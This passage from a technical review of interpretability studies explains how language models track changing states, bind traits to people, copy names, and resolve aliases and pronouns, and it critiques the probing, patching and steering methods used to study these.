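| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B behaves as the matching account predicts, but the query shift changed which tag received the most attention in only 47% of texts. The larger Gemma shows a similar pattern, with effects about a tenth as large. In the Llama models, shifting the keys moved attention, but shifting the query had little effect or moved attention slightly in the wrong direction, and the two shifts did not cancel out when combined. Oh and Demberg conclude that all four models rebind during retrieval but implement it differently, with the Llama models relying mainly on the keys. There is evidence for a small circuit in all four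 models, but clear evidence for matching between queries and keys only in Gemma2-9B.

The study also leaves open what happens when swaps depend on each other. Suppose the text swaps R with S and then S with T, so Box T now holds the rabbit. To find the rabbit by remapping, a model has to apply the later swap first, which turns tag 2 into 1, and then the earlier one, which turns 1 into 0. Each further swap in the chain can add another step, but a model has a fixed number of layers for these steps.

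### Models trained to compose permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied long chains of this kind. Each token in their sequences is a permutation, an instruction that reorders three or five objects. They trained small models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations, and required the resulting order after every one:

loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | a₀ … aₜ)

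Here aₜ is the permutation at step t and sₜ is the order of the objects after it.

The obvious method is to update the order one step at a time, as sₜ = sₜ₋₁aₜ. If each update takes a layer, 100 steps need about 100 layers. A faster method uses the fact that permutations are associative, so that a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). The first layer combines neighbouring permutations, the second combines the resulting pairs, and so on. After layer l, the vector at step t encodes the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations:

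hₜ,ₗ = aₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁ … aₜ

Seven layers are enough for 128 steps.

Patches and probes should give different results depending on which of the two methods a model uses. With the associative method, the number of steps a probe can solve should roughly double with each layer. A patch that restores the sequence from its beginning should also have to cover more of it in deeper layers to recover the original answer. The trained models fitted this pattern, and there was no evidence that they updated one step at a time.

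A permutation is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps to produce, and the parity of the final order depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains. Some models used this as a shortcut. They computed the parity in their early layers, with heads that attended mostly to odd permutations, and used the associative method for the rest. These models tended to do worse on sequences longer than those in training. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the patterns are necessary for each method but don't prove that a model uses it.

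These networks do combine changes across layers, and the vector at each step comes to encode the complete arrangement. Tang and colleagues looked for both in models reading about boxes and found neither. But the trained networks don't seem to keep a running record either. The evidence suggests that they assemble the arrangement at each step from blocks of earlier permutations, rather than carrying it forward from the previous step.

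### Training, task format and the need to compose

The difference comes partly from the loss function, which penalised the permutation models whenever they lacked the full order after any step. They therefore could not wait for a question before working out the order. A general language model reading about boxes only has to predict the next word, which after one operation often begins another. A complete record of seven boxes would do little to improve that prediction.

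Tang and colleagues emphasise the format, in which operations name the objects, so the answer is always a word in the text. After "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2", the key is in Box 2 wherever it had been before, so the last sentence that mentions the key gives its location. No single permutation can determine a position in this way, because each one moves whatever the earlier ones left there. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting such problems by the algebra of their updates and putting retrieval in a separate class. The box task with uniquely named objects seems close to pure retrieval, except for instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which Kim and Schuster's best model had more trouble with.

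Written answers show a similar difference. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models solved problems about people moving along a line by collecting one person's moves and adding them up out of sequence, for example as 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This works because the order of additions doesn't matter. When the people swapped places instead, each person's position depended on everyone's swaps and their order, and the weaker models failed to update the state coherently.

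Training on a tracking task is probably not enough by itself to produce the associative method. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a transformer learned to find the value of a variable in 17-line programs by using its residual stream as addressable memory, with attention heads carrying information between positions. This seems more like the lookups in pretrained models than like combining permutations.

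None of these studies separates the effect of training from the effect of format. To do so, one could train the same model on box texts and require it to state the contents of every box after each operation, or test an ordinary language model on long chains of swaps and look for the associative pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas say they don't know whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

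### Old values that stay in the text

Conversations are a more natural test because people change their minds. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight models on dialogues in which, for example, a user changes a detail of a booking. Probes chose between the old and new values, so chance accuracy was 50%. After the change, their accuracy was about 87–90% at the mention of the old value and 89–94% at the mention of the new one. This much follows from the architecture, since later tokens can't alter earlier vectors.

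A model could still store the current value at the token just before it acts, but a probe there identified which value was current only 48–59% of the time. In a related test, probes at that token recovered the exact value 18–31% of the time. When the researchers supplied the name of the detail in question, accuracy at that name rose to 62–94%. The values became readable once the prompt specified which one was needed, much as the contents of a box did at the end of the question.

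Where the probe got the current value wrong, three of the larger models still chose the right value 76–82% of the time, so they must have had that information in a form or place that the probe missed. The probe's low score therefore doesn't mean that the models lacked the information. Tang and colleagues' global probes could have missed information in the same way.

Dokme and Heck also blocked attention to the mention of a value. This lowered the model's support for that value by an average of 14.66 log-probability units if it was current, and by 6.31 if the user had since replaced it. Some drop was expected in both cases because blocking attention hid the only mention, but the size of the second drop shows that the replaced value still had an effect.

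Recent models can still lose track of an entity's state when the history is long enough. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on logs of 2,048 operations, in which the right answer depended on a long chain of transfers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the final state, so the difficulty lies in reconstructing that state from its history. These models reason in writing before they answer, so the scores measure more than a single pass through the layers.

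Guo and colleagues used a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, to test whether correcting an update has a lasting effect. They took dialogues in which the model gave an outdated value and replaced the attention key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when it came after the rest of the dialogue, which mentioned the old value again. Correcting the update was not enough because the old value could still override the new one when the model answered.

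## Information used for some questions and not for others

Bogdan and Lindsey tested a model on lists of people and found that it uses the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens only for some questions. Editing that copy changed the answers in two of their four tests and had almost no effect in the other two.

### Reading two people from one token

In the probing experiment, Qwen3-32B read texts that describe eight people in turn, with four sentences for each. One person, for example, is described as going back over conversations hours later. At each of the 32 full stops, the researchers recorded the model's activations and tried to recover from them the traits of everyone introduced so far. There were 15 possible traits, so guessing would be right about 6.7% of the time.

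An ordinary probe gives one answer per vector, so at a full stop in Bob's description it would have to name the same trait for Alice as for Bob. The multi-slot probe has several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns which of them to consult for which person. In simplified notation:

slot classifier: sₖ(x, t) = wₖ,ₓ · hₜ

routing weights: rₖ(t, e) ≥ 0, with Σₖ rₖ(t, e) = 1

combined score of trait x for person e = Σₖ rₖ(t, e) sₖ(x, t)

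Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and wₖ,ₓ is the direction that slot k uses for trait x. The classifiers are the same at every position, while the routing weights depend on the position and the person. As an invented example, suppose that at the end of Bob's description the first slot favours "cool" and the second favours "tall". If the routing weights are 0.95 and 0.05 for Bob, and the reverse for Alice, the probe predicts the right trait for each person from a single activation.

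Training alone determined what each slot was for. One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot, came to read the person the text was describing. Another, the prior-entity slot, came to read the person described just before. Both slots are defined by role, so Alice's trait is in the current-entity slot on her own tokens and in the prior-entity slot on Bob's. An order ID would instead mark Alice as second in the list throughout.

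| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

These accuracies look low because they include people from much earlier in the text. There are 144 combinations of a full stop and a person already introduced. The current person accounts for 32 of them and the previous person for 28. If every combination counts equally, a probe that was always right about the current person and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that was also always right about the previous person would score about 46%. The actual scores for one and two slots are close to these figures, which fits the researchers' report that accuracy is high for the two nearest people and drops steeply after that. The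 main exception is the first person in the list, whose trait can still be decoded much later, and this accounts for much of the gain from a third slot.

Separate classifiers for every combination of position and person showed the same pattern, with an overall accuracy of 50.3%, so the pattern does not seem to come from the design of the probe. The two main slots also appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing people, including themselves.

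Directions in one slot are largely orthogonal to directions in the other, so their dot products are close to zero. Attention heads and MLPs read activations through dot products, so a head that detects "the current person is tall" will respond very little to a token that encodes "the previous person is tall". To use information about the previous person, the model needs a component that reads the directions in that person's slot.

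### Two questions that draw on the previous person

The interventions used simpler lists of six people, with one four-token sentence per person, and 200 trials per question. Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, so that the next token would give the answer.

In the first test, the question after the list was "Who came after Alice?" The second text for the patch had Alice and Carol in each other's places, along with their traits:

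| Text | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Zed | Alice | Bob | Carol | David | Elaine |
| Source | Zed | Carol | Bob | Alice | David | Elaine |

The right answer is Bob for the target text and David for the source text. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the source run into the target run. Those two sentences are identical in both texts, so this patch changes only the information their tokens carry about other people. After the patch, David's tokens encode Alice as the previous person. As predicted, the patch raised the logit of "David" and lowered the logit of "Bob".

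Patching only the keys had a larger effect than patching only the values. That makes sense if the model searches for a token marked "the previous person is Alice" and then reads the name of the person there. The mark belongs in the key, and the value holds the name, which is the same in both texts. Models can continue a repeated phrase in a similar way, by marking each token with the token before it and later searching for that mark. Here the mark is the previous person instead of the previous token.

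The second test asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. None did, and the researchers tried to make the model report a conflict by steering. They averaged the activations at trait tokens over 1,000 lists to get a vector v_prior(x) for each trait x of the previous person. At "cool", they then added

Δ = λ (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

Alice was still described as tall in the text, but the activation at "cool" had now shifted towards representing an uncool predecessor. Adding this vector to the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely.

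Adding the same vector to the keys and values at "cool" did not make the model report a conflict. This suggests that the MLPs compare the traits at Bob's token, where one vector encodes both, and that later positions read the result. If the two traits were instead retrieved separately and compared at the final token, steering the keys and values should have worked.

As a comparison, the researchers also steered Alice's own trait in the current-entity slot. Steering in either direction raised the logit of "yes", which they attribute to general damage. The test is therefore good evidence that the model uses the prior-entity slot to find conflicts, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much Alice's own tokens contribute.

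### Two questions that leave it unused

In the third test, a user asked for an opinion on the list and a possible plot. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, which went through several traits and ended with a question about whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source text, but in the target text she was funny and nobody was tall.

Patching Alice's own tokens made the model favour "yes". Patching Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, although they now encoded a tall predecessor.

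The fourth test used the same request, but the prepared reply ended with "The tall character is named". Alice was tall in the target text, and Carol was tall in the source text. Patching the tokens of Alice and Carol moved the answer towards "Carol". Patching those of Bob and David did not, even though Bob's tokens encode that the previous person is Alice and that the previous person is tall, which would in principle be enough to answer.

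Bogdan and Lindsey also mention that when they had the model recite the whole list, steering with prior-entity directions did not change what it recited.

| Question | When the model sees the question | Edit to the next person's tokens | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | After the list | Patch | Moves to David |
| Do neighbours have opposite traits? | Before the list and again after it | Steering of the MLP input | "Yes" becomes more likely |
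| Is anyone tall? | After the list | Patch | Virtually none |
| Who is tall? | After the list | Patch | Virtually none |

The tests differ in more than the question. In the conflict test, the prompt specified what to look for before the list, so the model's activations over the list may already have differed from those in the other tests. That test also used steering, while the others used patching. Comparing the first test with the last two avoids both problems, but the first concerns the previous person's identity and the third concerns that person's trait.

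A small change to the fourth test would remove most of these differences. The researchers could keep its texts and its patch to Bob's and David's tokens, but ask "Who came after the tall person?" The answer is Bob in the target text and David in the source text. If the patch changed this answer to David but still had no effect on "Who is tall?", the same edit to the same information would affect the answer to one question but not the other.

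The difference may come from what training rewards. Every trait in the prior-entity slot has already appeared in the current-entity slot one sentence earlier, so a model looking for tall people gains nothing by searching both slots. For "Who came after Alice?", Alice's tokens can't contain the answer, because Bob comes later in the text. This would explain why a model learns to search for the previous person only when the question is about a neighbour, though Bogdan and Lindsey did not test the explanation.

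### Whether an intact copy could hide the effect

A second copy of the same information can mask the effect of a patch. The fourth test left such a copy in place, because Alice's own tokens still marked her as tall. The model might use the copy on Bob's tokens only when it can't use the one on Alice's.

An attention head could behave this way. Suppose its match score is 12 for Alice's own token and 6 for the copy. The softmax then gives the copy a weight of about 0.0025, and changing the copy would have no visible effect. Without the match on Alice's own token, nearly all the weight would go to the copy.

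This explanation is much weaker for "Is anyone tall?" In that test, the unedited tokens described nobody as tall. Alice being funny is no evidence against somebody being tall, so it shouldn't outweigh a copy of "tall". Any such copy that the model could read for this question should have raised the logit of "yes". The third test is therefore better evidence of non-use than the fourth.

One experiment could decide the matter for the fourth question:

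1. Let the model read the list normally, so that Bob's tokens acquire their copy of Alice's trait.
2. Block attention from the question and the reply to Alice's sentence, before the softmax, so that the attention can move to other tokens.
3. Ask who is tall. If the model can no longer find Alice, the copy isn't usable for this question even as a reserve.
4. If it still answers "Alice", patch Bob's tokens and see whether the answer follows.
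5. Under the same block, ask who came after Alice. A correct answer would confirm that the copy has survived and that the model can read it.

Alice should not be first in the list, because information about the first person persists on many later tokens.

### Copying a name without access to it

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that is something close to the second and third steps, with names instead of traits. Qwen3-8B-Base had to repeat a famous name in short prompts, using 100 names and five prompts. One prompt contained a statement that Einstein was a friend, followed by a question about the friend's name.

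The researchers cut attention from one token x to another token y by removing y's contribution after the softmax:

output(x) = Σⱼ≠y weight(x, j) vⱼ

The other weights keep their values. When the position that produces the answer could not attend to the name, almost every reply gave a wrong name or no name. The other tokens in the prompt still attended to "Einstein", so they could have stored the name, but the model did not recover it from them.

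In a second experiment, only the answer position could attend to the name. Almost half the time, the model then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for Orwell. In two of the five prompts, it often failed altogether. Given a list with an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute, it picked the mouse as the person.

In those two prompts, the answer position attended much less than normal to the name in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its normal strength, nearly all the replies referred to the right person again. Restoring the other tokens' attention to the name only in layers 5 and 6 also improved exact copying substantially. He and colleagues conclude that the surrounding tokens guide attention to the name but don't store the name themselves.

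This resembles Bogdan and Lindsey's first test, in which Bob's tokens held a mark that helped the model find an answer. Perhaps the information a later token carries about an earlier entity often helps the model find an answer but seldom supplies the content of its reply.

However, the cut was poorly suited to finding a reserve copy. In the example with match scores of 12 and 6, removing the stronger match after the softmax leaves the copy's weight at 0.0025, whereas removing it before the softmax would raise that weight to nearly 1. He and colleagues sensibly chose the first method for their question, because it leaves attention to unrelated tokens unchanged. The method could still reveal a reserve copy, since later layers can respond to the loss, but a null result is weaker evidence against one. The prompts also had no second person whose tokens could serve the same role as Bob's.

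The model recovered more of the names only when the prompt added a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, and even then it recovered a minority. Wrong descriptions did not help, and "a human" helped very little. The researchers infer that a description can store the name if it is correct and closely associated with the person. They argue that the model could not have guessed the name from the description, since "a physicist" also fits Newton.

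That argument is weak for a list of famous people. A model asked to name a physicist may well guess Einstein, and replacing the description with a wrong one or with "a human" would remove that clue. Blocking attention from the description to the name would separate the two explanations, because if the gain remained, it would have come from guessing.

The study also identified which of the model's 36 layers do the copying. When only 8 to 12 consecutive layers could read the name, the model never produced it if those layers were in its first half. Layers around the 20th and near the end contributed most, while those around the 24th contributed less. A probe that succeeds only in early layers would therefore be poor evidence that a token holds anything the model could copy into an answer.

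### Two bindings on one token

If a token can carry information about two people, a model might also be able to store two complete bindings there. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that seem to require it:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

When the model reads "food", it has to connect that word with Alice preparing and with Bob consuming. The researchers then started a reply such as "Alice is the one who prepares" and checked whether the model continued with "food" or "drinks". They made 100 texts and used four such openings for each. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

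Two control versions worded the same facts differently. One used a separate sentence for each fact, as in "Alice prepares food." The other put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Guessing between the two objects would be right half the time. But a score of 75% doesn't show that a model understood the sentences either. If it stored one correct binding for each object and guessed about the other, it would get half the questions right from memory and half of the rest by luck:

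0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing. Several larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect on the separate sentences and did substantially better with the object first than on the original version. These results rule out a general failure to remember four facts and make the number of bindings at the object a plausible cause.

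Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently, though newer models may do better. Within each model family, the stronger model always did better.

The scores don't show how the successful models did it, but Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The model might combine each person and verb into a single vector and store both vectors at "food". It might keep two slots there, each with a person and a verb. Or it might store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

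A model may also succeed without storing two bindings. It could find "Alice prepares" when it reaches the question and then look for the next object in the text, much as the models in the box task seem to gather the relevant clauses only once the question appears. The example also allows a shortcut because its two sentences mirror each other. A model that stores only that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks can infer the rest from the rule that each person prepares the item they don't consume. Texts in which the second pair of facts doesn't follow from the first would rule out this shortcut.

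A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem more simply, by restating the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." and then answering from that version, which has one binding per sentence. A correct answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence about what a single token can hold.

### The comparison with blindsight

In blindsight, people with damage to the visual system can guess the location of an object more accurately than chance while reporting that they see nothing. Bogdan and Lindsey warn against treating models too much like people, but suggest that steering the prior-entity slot produces something similar, because the model reacts to the added information but cannot state it on its own.

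Two steering results together are the closest example of information being used for some questions and not for others. After the researchers add "the previous person is uncool", the model is more likely to report a conflict, but steering of this kind doesn't change how it describes the person when it recites the list.

The other results fit the comparison with blindsight less well. People with blindsight succeed when they have to guess between given options. "Is anyone tall?" is a question of that form, since the model has to say yes or no, but the prior-entity slot had no effect on the answer. The slot did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?", which calls for an explicit verbal answer. The results of the four tests differ between questions about how neighbours are related and questions about one person, rather than between reacting and reporting.

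In ordinary text, the model can also output that Alice is tall, because it retrieves this from her own tokens. Only one of its copies of the information is unavailable for that answer. A person with blindsight, by contrast, has no second view of the same object that they can report.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study that comes closer to the division needed for the comparison. It looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bogdan and Lindsey are among the co-authors, so the study isn't independent support for their interpretation.

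The researchers measured how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over token positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output weights gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at layer ℓ. Moving the activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this readout the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of activations that are combinations of a small number of these directions.

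One experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question and gave the model four kinds of task. When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it could still tell whether the text switched languages partway through. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two tasks on essentially every trial and to the other two hardly at all, although the lens found the language's name about equally often in all four.

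This comparison is cleaner than the one between the four entity tests because the edit was the same kind of exchange for every task. The model evidently continued in Spanish by using other information about the language, which the exchange left in place.

The study also shows that the size of an encoding can be a poor predictor of its use. In experiments where the model had to name an item it had thought of, the part of a concept's vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector, with both changes scaled to the same strength.

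Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with the two entity slots, arguing that in both cases a model holds the same information in two formats and can report it from only one. They also compare their results with blindsight. That comparison is better founded here, because the tasks unaffected by the exchange were ones like continuing a text, which require no statement about the language. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at the invitation of the study's researchers, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point to similar divisions in people. For example, some visual illusions alter what someone reports seeing but not necessarily how they move. They urge caution about such parallels because a language model has no body or lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

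The parallel with entity slots assumes that the prior-entity slot lies outside the J-space, which the four tests leave open. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because a later token can hold earlier items in a form that the model could report. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, about six earlier words were still visible through the lens at a later comma, though only one or two at any single layer. However, this result was for single words rather than people's traits, and it came from a different model.

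Applying the lens at "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." would test the assumption directly. If "tall" appeared there, the model would have Alice's trait in a reportable form but not use it to answer whether anyone is tall. If "tall" did not appear, the two studies might be describing the same division.

The lens would help less with the sentences about food and drinks, even though Gurnee and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models that handled those sentences best. It could show that "Alice", "prepares", "Bob" and "consumes" are all active at "food", but not which name goes with which verb.

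## Recognising an entity under another name or through an unstated step

In the texts so far, each person had one name and each box one label. Ordinary writing can refer to the same man as "Barack Obama", "Obama", "the 44th president" or "he". A reader who learns something about him under one of these expressions can use it when he appears under another. A model can do this reliably only if it recognises that the expressions all refer to one entity.

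A direct test would change the model's information about Obama under one expression and then ask about him under another. Most of the studies below instead measure how similar the activations for two expressions are, or edit activations at one expression and ask questions that use the same one. Most also concern well-known people, places and things. A model can have facts about these in its weights, so the text only has to identify the entity.

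### Clusters of mentions

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, separate two difficulties. One expression can refer to different entities, as "Oxford" can mean the university or the city, which they call ambiguity. One entity can also have several expressions. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team, for example, and this is variability. They measured both:

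ambiguity of an expression = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

variability of an entity = mean over pairs of its names of (edit distance / length of the longer name)

Here pᵢ is the share of uses in which the expression refers to entity i, and the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other.

The researchers ran about 160,000 sentences with labelled entities through five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and recorded the vector at the last token of each mention. They repeated each sentence within the input and used the second copy, so that the vector at a name could also reflect the words after it.

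If a model recognises Joe Biden under different names, the vectors at his mentions should lie close together and apart from those of other people. Sakata and colleagues took the average of his vectors, formed a cluster around it, and scored the cluster:

purity = share of the vectors in the cluster that refer to Biden

inverse purity = share of the vectors referring to Biden that lie in the cluster

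F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

If a data set mentions Biden 15 times and the cluster contains 12 vectors, 9 of them from those mentions, the purity is 0.75 (9/12), the inverse purity is 0.60 (9/15) and the F1 score is 0.67. The researchers plotted F1 against the difficulty of the mentions and took the area under the curve, which roughly averages F1 over easy and hard mentions.

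At the best layer of each model, the score was 0.8–0.9 for ambiguity and 0.66–0.8 for variability. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data by expression for ambiguity and by entity for variability. Much of the performance depends on context. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous expressions rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, where the vectors for the country Georgia had separated from those for the US state. The score for variable names rose from 0.3 to 0.81. It was much lower for names with almost nothing in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for one basketball team, which had an F1 of 0.5.

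These scores probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The researchers reduced each vector to 20 numbers using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate the labelled entities. Like a probe, this method uses the labels to find the clusters, so they may not be a prominent pattern in the activations. Ordinary word vectors, which are the same in every context, scored much lower after the same treatment. But the researchers didn't apply it to the random vectors in the comparison, so we don't know how much separation the method would create from noise.

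Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model says the same things about an entity under its different names. They chose 20 organisations whose alternative names are similar to each other and 20 whose names are very different, and had Llama 2 7B complete sentences about when each organisation was founded and where it is headquartered. On average, 71% of an organisation's names led to its most common completion in the first group, compared with 39% in the second.

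So the model's completions under one name often don't carry over to another. The researchers attribute this to blurred clusters, but they did not change the clusters to test whether the completions would change too. The two groups also contained different organisations. An organisation with very different names may have an old or rare one that hardly appeared in the training data, and the model would then complete the sentence badly even if the clusters were perfect.

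They came closer to an intervention by patching the vector from a mention of San Diego, for example, into a question about whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. With vectors from an early layer, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Later layers can therefore use the identity information in an early vector. But the model was only slightly more accurate on entities with well-separated clusters. The clustering F1 score had a correlation of about 0.18 with accuracy, so it accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

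### Neurons that respond to one entity

If the model recognises an entity under several names, some component might respond to all of them. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such components among MLP neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

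For each of 200 popular entities, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron at the last token of the name and standardised its activation against general prompts to get a value z. Then they ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

which favours neurons that respond strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about it. They call the top neuron the entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these cells were in layers 0 to 5.

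To suppress a cell, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor, which they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, suppressing Obama's cell reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, but reduced the score for Trump only to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

Yona and colleagues treat this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But a negative factor makes the neuron subtract the vector it would normally add, which does more than remove the signal. The result at −3 shows that the opposite of Obama's signal prevents the model from recalling facts about him. Testing whether the model needs the signal would require a factor of 0, or a value that the neuron takes in ordinary texts about other people.

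The second experiment activated a cell where the text named nobody. The researchers replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and set the vector at X to the average over many entities. Then they set the cell's activation to

m + α(v − m)

where m is its average value and v is its value for the entity in question. They used only questions that the model could answer with the real name in place, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. On these 109 questions, activating the right cell led to a correct answer 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell, or none, did so 1.8% of the time.

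That is a large difference for a change to one neuron, and using the top five neurons instead helped in only one case. But the test was generous, because the researchers tried values of α from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best, although only α = 1 matches the level the real name produces. The 109 questions also came only from entities whose cells had already passed the suppression test.

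There is less evidence on aliases. When the researchers repeated the search with different spellings of "Barack Obama", most led to the same top neuron. The same happened with the acronym and full name of the FBI, and with "Paris" in several languages and scripts. This suggests that these neurons respond to something more general than one string of letters. But the researchers did not suppress Obama's neuron and then ask about him under a misspelling, which would test whether the model relies on that neuron for both spellings.

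The list of cells also gives reason to think that some of these neurons may respond to a word such as "Madrid", however a text spells it, rather than to one entity. Atlético de Madrid, a football club, has the same top neuron as the city of Madrid. The Empire of Japan shares one with Japan, and Helen of Troy shares one with Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each name, where both names in a pair have the same word.

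Of the six other models, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model tuned to follow instructions, matched these results closely. It had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B had cells in its early layers too, but weaker effects. In the other four families, the neurons were spread over more layers, and far fewer passed either test:

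| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In those four families, the top neuron stayed the same only 30–50% of the time when the form of the name changed. Access to an entity through a single neuron therefore seems to be more a feature of some models than a general solution. The other models may spread the same information over many neurons, which this search was not designed to find.

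### Pronouns

A pronoun can refer to almost anyone, so a model has to use the text to connect it to a particular person. Gautam and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the pronoun fidelity task. In one example, the text says that a technician thought "they" had been having a bad day, and the next sentence is about a customer and uses "she". The model then has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair" with "they". People make virtually no errors on the task, but adding a single sentence about a second person reduced models' accuracy by 34%.

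The right answer is "they". Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compare three cues that could determine what the model says:

- Binding leads to "they", the pronoun that the text connected to the technician.
- Recency leads to "she", the last pronoun in the text.
- Stereotype leads to "he", which texts often use for technicians.

They searched for each cue in the activations with distributed alignment search. The method learns a rotation R of the activations so that a cue occupies a few of the rotated dimensions, and then replaces only those dimensions with their values from a second text:

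h′ = R⁻¹(M R h_source + (I − M) R h_base)

M selects the chosen dimensions. The score is the share of cases in which the model then gives the pronoun the cue predicts. This method patches only a subspace, which is chosen by training it to produce the predicted answer.

In six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers found a subspace for each cue, with scores at the best layer ranging from 0.60 to 1.00. They then tested the subspaces on three sets of texts, each meant to isolate one cue. The binding and stereotype subspaces succeeded and failed on the same texts, while the recency subspace behaved differently. The results therefore support two separable subspaces, one for the pronoun that goes with the occupation and one for the latest pronoun, although the paper's conclusion describes three.

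Even the evidence for binding in the first of these is uncertain. In the paper's example of a text pair meant to isolate binding, the only pronoun in the second text is "she", which is both the technician's pronoun and the most recent one. If the patched model outputs "she", either binding or recency could be the cause. In four of the six models, the recency subspace was the most effective of the three on this set.

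To estimate how much each cue contributes, Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' preferences among "he", "she" and "they":

logit(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

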